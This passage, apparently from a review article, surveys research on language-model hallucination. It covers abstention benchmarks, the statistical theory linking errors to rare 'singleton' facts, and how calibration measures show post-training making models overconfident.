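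The prompts ask whether the thing exists, what it means, when it appeared or happened, and where. For some terms, further prompts ask about the origin of the name, its uses and related concepts. The models reply freely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether each reply abstains. A reply counts as abstaining if it denies that the thing exists, expresses uncertainty, asks for context or suggests a typing error. The hallucination rate is the share of all replies that don't abstain. On a sample of 120 replies, the judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

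### Asking whether a thing exists and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, but only six of them on all the names. These six are open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows their hallucination rates, averaged over the 17 categories of names.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
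| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

On average, the models fabricated 16.2% of the time when asked whether something exists and 33.4% when asked what it means. Without Gemma 3, the averages would be about 10% and 23%.

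Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to presupposition. A model can answer "Is this a real term?" with a plain "no", but "What does this term mean?" implies that the term is real, so the model has to contradict the user to say otherwise. The explanation is plausible, and five of the six models did better on existence than on every other question, though Mistral did only slightly better. But Llama 3.1 8B was less likely to invent a date or a place than to accept that the thing existed, so presupposition can't be the only factor. Whatever the cause, the finding is a problem for users, who usually ask what an unfamiliar term means. That question led to the most fabrication in every model in the table except Qwen 2.5 7B, for which it came a close second.

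When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Gemma 3 12B answered North Tarrytown, New York, and gave a second name for the disaster. Qwen 3 8B correctly answered that no such event seems to be documented, but then added a false story about a train derailment that briefly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta.

Qwen's reply counts as an abstention. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 made specific claims about related things. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or non-existent, so about one abstention in six still misled the user, although the sample is small. The benchmark's scores don't count these errors.

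### Larger, specialised and reasoning models

The other models answered questions about smaller sets of roughly 1,000 names each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the most capable of the 21, hallucinated on 35% of questions about what an invented term means but only 2% of questions about when it emerged. For invented events, places and works, its hallucination rates on all four questions were between 29% and 36%.

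Larger models weren't reliably better at abstaining. Within the Qwen 3 family, abstention generally improved up to 14 billion parameters and then got worse. On questions about the location of invented entities, the 14B model hallucinated 16% of the time and the 32B model 43%. Specialised training also had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. But SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral 7B, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for Mistral itself.

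Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinate more, which is consistent with the AbstentionBench results, but their own evidence for this is weak. They tested only two reasoning models and compared neither with the model it came from. Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, did worse than both on nearly every question.

They also found that GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. On questions about where an invented term came from, the rate fell from 73% to 44%. However, these rates cover only the replies that the model finished. At medium effort, it ran out of tokens on three quarters of those questions, and the quarter it finished may well have been unrepresentative.

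All 21 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't serve as estimates for the leading models of late 2026.

### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that results on invented names such as "entermolecule chemistry" matter, even though few people ask about them, because models treat invented names much like rare real ones. To test this, they collected rare names, which occur at most 15 times in Dolma, and common names, which occur at least 500 times. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name. The rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare names and 0.322 with those for common names.

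The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare names. With common names, they more often accepted that the named thing existed and declined only the particular question, for example by saying that a concept has no date of origin.

This is decent evidence that invented names predict how readily a model abstains on rare ones, but it doesn't show how often the model is wrong about them. Any details a model gives about an invented thing are false, but its explanation of a rare disease may be right, and the comparison didn't check those explanations. The low correlation for common names could be partly an artefact. If models seldom abstain on common names, their abstention rates hardly vary, which tends to weaken any correlation. Dolma is the training text of only one of the eight models compared, OLMo-7B, so for the other seven, a low count in Dolma is only a proxy for rarity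 in their training text.

The three models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common ones. Llama 3.1 8B's 7.3% in the main table may therefore be partly due to a general tendency not to answer.

### Expert questions with real answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, uses real facts, so it can measure whether a model answers correctly as well as whether it abstains. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. To answer a typical question, a model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

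A program based on a language model writes the questions from authoritative sources and then revises them. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program narrowed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removes questions it can't repair, such as one about the exact date a page of software documentation was last changed.

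The models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. Another model sorts the replies into four groups. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of replies that aren't fully correct.

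The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct replies minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100. A model that always abstains scores 0, which would have placed it fourth in the original ranking of 36 models. *AA-Omniscience* acknowledges this weakness but points out that no model came close to always abstaining. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions.

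The test is weaker evidence than PopQA about the effects of sparse training data, because it doesn't record how rare each fact is. Only an expert should be able to answer the questions, and the developers tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The error rate on questions selected this way will be higher than on questions people ordinarily ask.

### How the most accurate model can have a high hallucination rate

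A model that never abstains, and never gives a partial answer, has a hallucination rate of 100% whether it knows 10% of the answers or 90%. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is the product of two numbers:

share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The first factor reflects missing knowledge, and the second reflects a failure to abstain when knowledge is missing. Developers can improve either one without improving the other.

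The table applies this to four models. It uses the published index and hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the published index and accuracy for the others. The remaining figures are calculated from these, so they could be off by a few points. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has a different set of questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the older ones.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
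|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis' ranking at the time. It gave far more correct answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader on the index in the original paper, but also more wrong ones, because it answered nearly every question. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on version 1.1, has a milder form of this problem. When it can't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer about two times in three.

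Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on version 1.1 of the index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. That order depends on subtracting as much for a wrong answer as is added for a right one. In the table, Fable gets about 9 more questions per hundred right than Carbon does and about 17 more wrong, so it would outscore Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than roughly half a point.

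Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Some of the questions are public, so developers might train on them. If they did, their models should score higher on the public questions than on the private ones. Across 86 models, the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

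### Knowing more and guessing less

Larger models generally know more. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy in the first ranking, and Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that its size might explain this, since Elon Musk had said it had 3 trillion parameters. But one of the smallest models has the lowest hallucination rate on the original question set. *AA-Omniscience* lists MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, at 1%. A model of that size can't know many expert facts, so it must decline nearly every question.

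GPT-6 Astra is a better example of progress in abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that its hallucination rate at maximum effort was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy rose by 4 points. The lower hallucination rate alone would have cut the number of wrong answers by about 45%, and the gain in accuracy contributed much less to the reduction.

Google's models changed even more. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro took first place with an index of 13, and its accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Those figures imply that it gave a wrong answer to well over 80% of the questions it didn't get right. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon is 11%. The question sets differ, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

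These results suggest that models don't necessarily fabricate obscure facts when they run out of knowledge. Carbon still lacks a full answer to about four in ten of these questions, but it rarely makes one up. However, the AA-Omniscience prompt includes an explicit instruction to abstain, which most users don't give. PhantomBench has no such instruction, but nobody seems to have published results on it for models as recent as Carbon.

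### Languages with little training text

A fact can be common in English text but rare in Swahili text. A model may then fail to recall the fact when asked in Swahili, even if it could have done so in English, and it may also be worse at recognizing that it doesn't know the answer.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. They took methods for deciding when a model should abstain, most of them developed on English, and applied them to other languages. Performance differed by up to 20.5% between languages with a lot of training text and those with little. They then had the model comment on its own proposed answer in several related languages before deciding whether to give it. For languages with little training text, this improved on the earlier methods by up to 9.2%.

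Both numbers are maxima, so the typical gap and gain were smaller, and the models are now two years old. Still, the result means that a low hallucination rate in English, the language of the tests described above, is a poor reason to trust the same model in Swahili.

### What web search changes

All these tests measure what a model can do from memory, but many assistants can look things up. For rare facts, this often solves the problem, since one good page is enough. Mallen and colleagues found that models given retrieved text did much better on obscure subjects than far larger models without it. On popular subjects, models working from memory remained competitive.

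Search can also help with names that don't exist. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstain on their invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They didn't measure how often. They expect search to help less with rare real terms, for which it returns a few loosely related pages, and with languages that have little material online, where a failed search may lead the model to deny that a real thing exists. Some hospitals and security agencies can't allow searches at all.

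A search that returns loosely related pages can make matters worse, since models tend to abstain less once they have documents to read, as Joren and colleagues found in their experiments. The problem is then missing premises rather than sparse training data, and the model has to detect that the pages don't contain enough to answer the question.

An assistant that decides when to search also has to detect gaps in its knowledge, because a model that is confident of a false answer has no reason to check it. *AA-Omniscience* suggests that models with little factual knowledge may suit this work if they abstain reliably, as Claude 4.5 Haiku does, because they can hand the questions they can't answer to a search tool. Some background knowledge still helps, since a model that doesn't recognise an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

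## The statistical theory of errors on rare facts

Models often invent answers about rare facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a statistical reason to expect this from any program trained to predict text. One example is a sentence about who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. It is useful for a phone keyboard to suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same program writes whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because its training data doesn't determine what most people had for lunch.

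Their argument applies only to such facts, which they call arbitrary. It does not cover systematic facts like 572 < 120,523, which a model can get right by learning the rules of arithmetic.

Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, later extended the theory to prompts and abstention in a September 2025 preprint that became a *Nature* paper in April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and Zhang did this work at OpenAI, and Vempala is at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The proofs are public, so readers can check the theorems without trusting OpenAI, which sells language models. Its commercial interest matters more for the interpretation, because Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended result of training objectives and benchmark scoring rather than an inherent deficiency of language models.

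### From writing statements to checking them

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing a statement and judging whether a statement is valid. They show that a language model can't be much better at writing valid statements than at judging validity. Statisticians have studied this kind of judgment for decades and know a lot about what causes errors in it.

1. Divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid ones.
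2. Build a test. Half of it consists of statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half consists of errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as a judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, count the statement as "valid", and otherwise as "invalid".
4. Count the share of the test on which this judge is wrong. This is the misclassification rate.

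Theorem 1 connects that rate to the errors the model makes when it writes:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error. The fraction |V|/|E|, the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, is tiny for most arbitrary facts. The term δ is the absolute difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

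The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can be wrong. When the judge accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.

If the judge rejects valid statements, the model has given them too little probability. When δ is zero, the statements below the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in the training text. The valid ones can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| in the model, so the rest must be on errors. Valid statements make up half the test, which again gives a factor of 2.

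Take one person whose birthday is not in the model's training data, and suppose the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. Because the judge accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the theorem gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

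### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Theorem 1 must also hold for a model that always replies "I don't know" and so makes no errors. Such a model gives all its probability to a reply that is rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1 and the lower bound is about zero. The theorem therefore gives a useful lower bound only for models with a small δ.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces such models. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text, which is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote. Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 70% of the training text, but the model gives them only 60% in total. Multiplying all their probabilities by a factor slightly above 1, and shrinking the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. The rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1 is exactly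 δ. If δ isn't zero, adjusting the factor can still reduce the loss, and large models are probably flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment.

Later training optimizes for other objectives, so it doesn't keep δ small. A model that has learned to abstain on arbitrary facts it hasn't seen must have a large δ.

δ compares the model's probabilities with the frequencies in its training text, and these papers call a small δ a weak form of calibration. In tests of assistants, calibration usually means agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure departs from the training frequencies, but it may well be right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident.

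### Turing's estimate of what is missing

Applying Theorem 1 to rare facts requires knowing how much the training data leaves out. Alan Turing found a simple way to estimate this from the data itself.

Suppose a sample contains ten mentions of birthdays: four of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and three of other people's, each mentioned in a single obituary. Turing's method estimates the probability that the next mention will be of someone new by dividing the number of people mentioned exactly once by the total number of mentions, which gives 3/10, or 30%.

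You can see why by removing one mention at a time and asking whether it would be new to someone who had seen only the other nine. Each of the three obituaries would be new, but the mentions of Einstein and Curie would not. Since three of the ten mentions would be new, the next one should be new about three times in ten.

The probability that the next item is new is called the missing mass, and the estimate of it is the singleton rate. The denominator is the number of mentions, not the number of people. Three of the five people in the sample appear only once, but the singleton rate is 30%, not 60%. (Kalai and colleagues give the example of "20% of birthday facts" appearing once, which is easy to misread in this way.)

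An estimate of the missing mass from ten mentions is very rough. An estimate from a sample of a million is within about half a percentage point of the true value with 95% probability, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof.

### The bound for birthdays

Theorem 3 combines the two ideas. It assumes that each question has a single correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. The training data contains correct answers and some replies of "I don't know", which also count as valid. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

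error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies).

If a person's birthday isn't in the training data, the model's output can't depend on it, so the proof can treat the date as if it were chosen after training. On average, the judge from Theorem 1 then misclassifies half the time on that person, and the factor of 2 turns this into an error rate of about 1. The total error rate is therefore roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

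For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates, so 2/|E| is 0.0055. Take a singleton rate of 0.20 and 100 million training examples. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The lower bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 = 0.18, minus δ. With the same singleton rate, other amounts of data give these results:

| Training examples (N) | Third term | Lower bound, before subtracting δ |
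|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | −0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

At N = 10,000, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is negative, so it gives no information. The bound becomes informative at around 330,000 examples. Its failure at smaller N is a weakness of the proof and doesn't mean that models trained on little data make fewer errors.

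Kalai and Vempala's original theorem works better with small samples because it subtracts only about 7/√N, or 0.07 at N = 10,000. But it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, a term that equals 0.82 for birthdays. The theorem therefore suits statements with a huge number of false variants, like the tuna sandwich example.

Theorem 3 also includes an upper bound. A program could store every answer in the training data, abstain on each question at the rate abstentions appear in the text, and otherwise guess a date at random. Its δ is zero, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the lower bound is nearly as high as it could be.

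The same program shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem. People write "I don't know" when they themselves lack the answer, so a model that imitates them abstains on the questions that puzzled the writers rather than on those whose answers are missing from its own training data.

### When the model can't represent the pattern

For a true-or-false question |E| is 1, so Theorem 3 subtracts 2 and is useless. Kalai and colleagues have another result for questions with a fixed list of options, which concerns a different source of error. Theorem 4 applies when each question has C options and exactly one valid reply:

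error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach, whatever its settings and threshold. There is no δ to subtract, but abstention can't count as a valid reply.

The paper's example is the trigram model, a common type in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of..." and "He lost it and was completely out of..." with either "her mind" or "his mind". In both cases the two preceding words are "out of", so the model can't distinguish the sentences. This makes opt equal to 1/2, and with two options the error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. If the model writes "her mind" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second, so its average error rate is 1/2 for every q, and more training data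 doesn't lower it.

Modern models have a milder version of the problem when they count letters. The OpenAI preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

### How much of this applies to logic

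Theorem 3 doesn't explain errors in deduction. If the premises settle a question, the answer isn't arbitrary and nothing is missing.

Theorem 4 is more relevant, since some models may be unable to separate valid conclusions from invalid ones. But nobody seems to have calculated opt, the error rate of the best judge of the model's type, for a current model on a task like PROLONG. For a question with two options, the factor 2 × (1 − 1/C) equals 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the model errs at least as often as that judge. This is close to a truism and couldn't have predicted how often GPT-5.5 would fail on deep problems.

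The letter-counting example suggests that some logical errors occur because the model can't represent the pattern. Written steps let a model do things it can't do in a single pass, which may be why they helped GPT-5.4 so much with deduction. That limitation plausibly explains errors in immediate answers, but it is a less convincing explanation when a reasoning model makes a mistake after writing thousands of tokens.

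The preprint lists two further causes of error that matter for logic. Some problems, such as decrypting a message without the key, are too hard for any practical algorithm, and large logic grid puzzles may be among them. Other problems differ from the training data, such as the question of whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Prompts that redefine a familiar symbol probably do too. These categories are sensible, but for most logic tasks they don't yield an error rate that an experiment could test.

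### Experiments with singletons

The *Nature* paper cites one experimental test of the theory. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained simple models on facts about films, whose frequency they could control. Monofacts are facts that appear exactly once, so the monofact rate is the singleton rate. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They drew 10,000 examples from these facts, had the model write 10,000 new ones, and counted how many of the new ones were false.

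As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of one half is compatible with the theory, because the bound is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose. Miao and Kearns don't treat the bound as an exact formula, since the coefficients varied a lot with the model and the data.

These were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Such a model picks a film's year from its genre alone. Like the trigram model, it must therefore make some errors because it can't represent the pattern, and the experiment can't separate these from errors due to rare facts.

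Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned transformers on short biographies, and lower singleton rates again led to fewer false statements. They then deliberately made the models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups. This experiment tests the theory better than the correlation between singleton rates and false statements does, because the singleton rate stayed the same and errors fell when miscalibration rose, as the theory allows.

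The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", presumably Kalai and Vempala. Their review doesn't cast doubt on the results, but it makes independent replication more valuable.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) provides indirect support. The researchers varied the singleton rate in training sets for two families of open models and counted discoveries, meaning new statements that turned out to be true. The models had to propose chemical formulas with given properties, or changes to a DNA sequence that would alter its regulatory activity in a specified way. The correct answers came from test data published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. More singletons consistently led to more discoveries, and the effect weakened when repeated training made calibration worse. The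 singleton rate seems to influence how readily a model goes beyond its training data, but the researchers didn't measure fabrication of arbitrary facts.

Their work also shows a limit of the original theory, which treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In chemistry, known compounds make some new formulas much more plausible than others. If a model proposes candidates that are each true with probability 1/2, it makes one false statement per discovery on average. At a probability of 1/10, it makes nine.

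### Errors about facts the model has learned

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a study from July 2026, shows that models make similar errors about facts they have learned, though it doesn't test the singleton bound. In one test, models without web access read a paragraph describing a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. They then had to choose between the two names. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, they chose wrongly on 2.5% to 37.2% of 2,925 questions. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the decisive fact on its own.

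The second test has 500 questions about everyday choices in which a familiar association points to the wrong option. One such question might be whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Gemini made 18 mistakes, GPT 44, Claude 81 and DeepSeek 182.

The study attributes these errors to common associations in the training text, which outweigh the detail that settles the question, much as common sentences influenced GPT-4's decoding of ciphers. However, its mathematical model assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which nearly guarantees that the more frequent one wins. If this assumption generally held, models would choose the tempting option on nearly all the everyday questions, but even DeepSeek got 64% of them right. The errors are good evidence that missing knowledge isn't the only cause of false answers, but weaker evidence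 that frequency explains them.

The singleton bound also doesn't explain invented references. Most publications appear many times in training text, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have often invented references, so a low bound doesn't imply a low error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

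### Is fabrication inevitable?

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala derive bounds for pretrained models, before developers train them to follow instructions and to abstain. Despite the title, they explicitly reject the reading that hallucination is inevitable.

The theorems also assume idealised data. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would make more errors in real conditions, because real text contains mistakes and states the same fact in many ways. This is mostly right, but some differences from the idealised data would help the model. If the training text gives a person's star sign, about 30 birthdays are possible instead of 365, so a guess is slightly less likely to be wrong.

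Other papers reach stronger conclusions. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from hallucinating, under assumptions like those of the original theory. Under these assumptions, any model that writes statements outside its training data will, with high probability, also write false ones, and a larger training set doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. They also cite proofs that hallucination is inevitable that don't require calibration, including one from learning theory by Wu and colleagues.

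*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a more abstract problem, in which an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. For some collections of possible languages, no algorithm can keep its long-run rate of wrong strings below any level short of 100%. The same line of work shows that an algorithm can make only finitely many errors if the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be arranged in a numbered list. The impossibility therefore applies only to uncountable collections, and its implications for an assistant that answers questions about birthdays are unclear.

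The OpenAI preprint argues that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". It describes a program that never fabricates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". In a talk about the paper, Vempala said that later training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions, because the impossibility proofs cover systems that have to keep producing new statements, while the database program can decline to answer. The program refutes the claim that every language system must fabricate, but it is a poor model of a useful assistant because it would decline nearly everything people ask. As Kalai and Vempala point out, a model that gives every string some probability will occasionally produce a false one, so requiring ordinary models never to fabricate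 is too strict.

It would be more useful to know how low the error rate can go before a model abstains too often to be worth using. The theorems don't establish this limit because they don't cover how well a trained model can detect which facts it hasn't learned.

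## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A model can abstain at the right moments only if some signal identifies the answers it is likely to get wrong. Researchers look for this signal in several places, which often give conflicting results. For example, a model may write that it is 100% sure of an answer while its token probabilities indicate less certainty.

### Ways to read confidence

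The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the probability it gave each token of its answer. Researchers average these probabilities or convert them into perplexity, which is 1 if every token had a probability of 1 and higher otherwise. This takes little computation, but it works only if the developer reveals the probabilities. It also mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording, since a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris" even if it gives almost none to any other city. With reasoning models, the probabilities can be too high, because these models usually settle on an answer while reasoning and then write it down with high probability, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

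In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False".

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask for it as a percentage. This works with any assistant, but the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of its response. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that stated percentages tend to be too high, perhaps because models imitate the way people express certainty.

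One can also ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. A model that gives three different birthdays for one person is guessing. But asking 20 times costs about 20 times as much, and the software has to recognise that "7 March" and "March 7th" are the same answer. Agreement also can't expose an error that the model makes every time, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*

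Finally, researchers can train a probe on the model's internal activations, as Liu and colleagues did to detect unsolvable maths problems. This requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and the probe may fail on kinds of question it wasn't trained on.

### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and compute

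calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 39 are right (65%), and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 22 are right (55%). Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17.

If the model had stated 61% for all 100 answers, its calibration error would be zero, because 61 of them are right. But those percentages would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

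AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. The 61 right and 39 wrong answers above form 2,379 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 702 pairs and ties with the wrong one in 1,215, so AUROC is (702 + 607.5)/2,379, or 0.55.

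The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better, and the score reflects both calibration and separation.

| Confidence in the same 100 answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for 60 answers, 60% for 40 | 0.17 | 0.274 | 0.55 |
| 61% for all | 0 | 0.238 | 0.50 |
| 65% for 60 answers, 55% for 40 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.55 |
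| 100% for right answers, 0% for wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The third row shows the first row's percentages after rescaling. Rescaling removes the calibration error but leaves AUROC unchanged, because the answers are still ranked in the same order by confidence. It can therefore correct percentages that are too high, but it can't improve how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of confidence for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They gave it ordinary reasoning training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

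| Source of confidence | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

The model got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right. If its stated confidence had been 100% every time, its calibration error would have been 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50, exactly the figures in the first row. The same is true of the other sets, where it got 54% right. Its stated confidence was evidently 100% on nearly every answer. The same model's token probabilities were also far too high, but they separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other source in the table. A model can therefore have a usable confidence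 signal even when the percentages it states are worthless.

### Before and after post-training

Language models are first trained to predict text, which is called pretraining, and all later training is called post-training. The statistical theory gives a reason to expect good calibration before post-training, because pretraining keeps a model's probabilities close to the frequencies in its training text. Researchers often check calibration by plotting accuracy against confidence. On this plot, called a calibration curve, a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal.

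The standard early references on calibration are *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023). *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites both as finding that pretrained models are generally well calibrated and that post-training makes their calibration considerably worse.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that post-training made open models much less well calibrated. It compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. Each base model made only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors. Post-training raised the calibration error from 0.017 to 0.264 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. The change matters most on topics with little training data. When asked about unfamiliar names, the base models gave their answers a low probability, whereas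 the post-trained models gave fabricated answers a probability of at least 95%.

One likely cause of overconfidence is the reward used in post-training. Developers often use a second model to score replies, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes research in which such reward models gave higher scores to confident replies, whether or not they were correct. *SupportCal* (2026) cites a study in which overconfidence often grew even as performance improved, and proposes using information from the pretrained model to correct the post-trained model's confidence.

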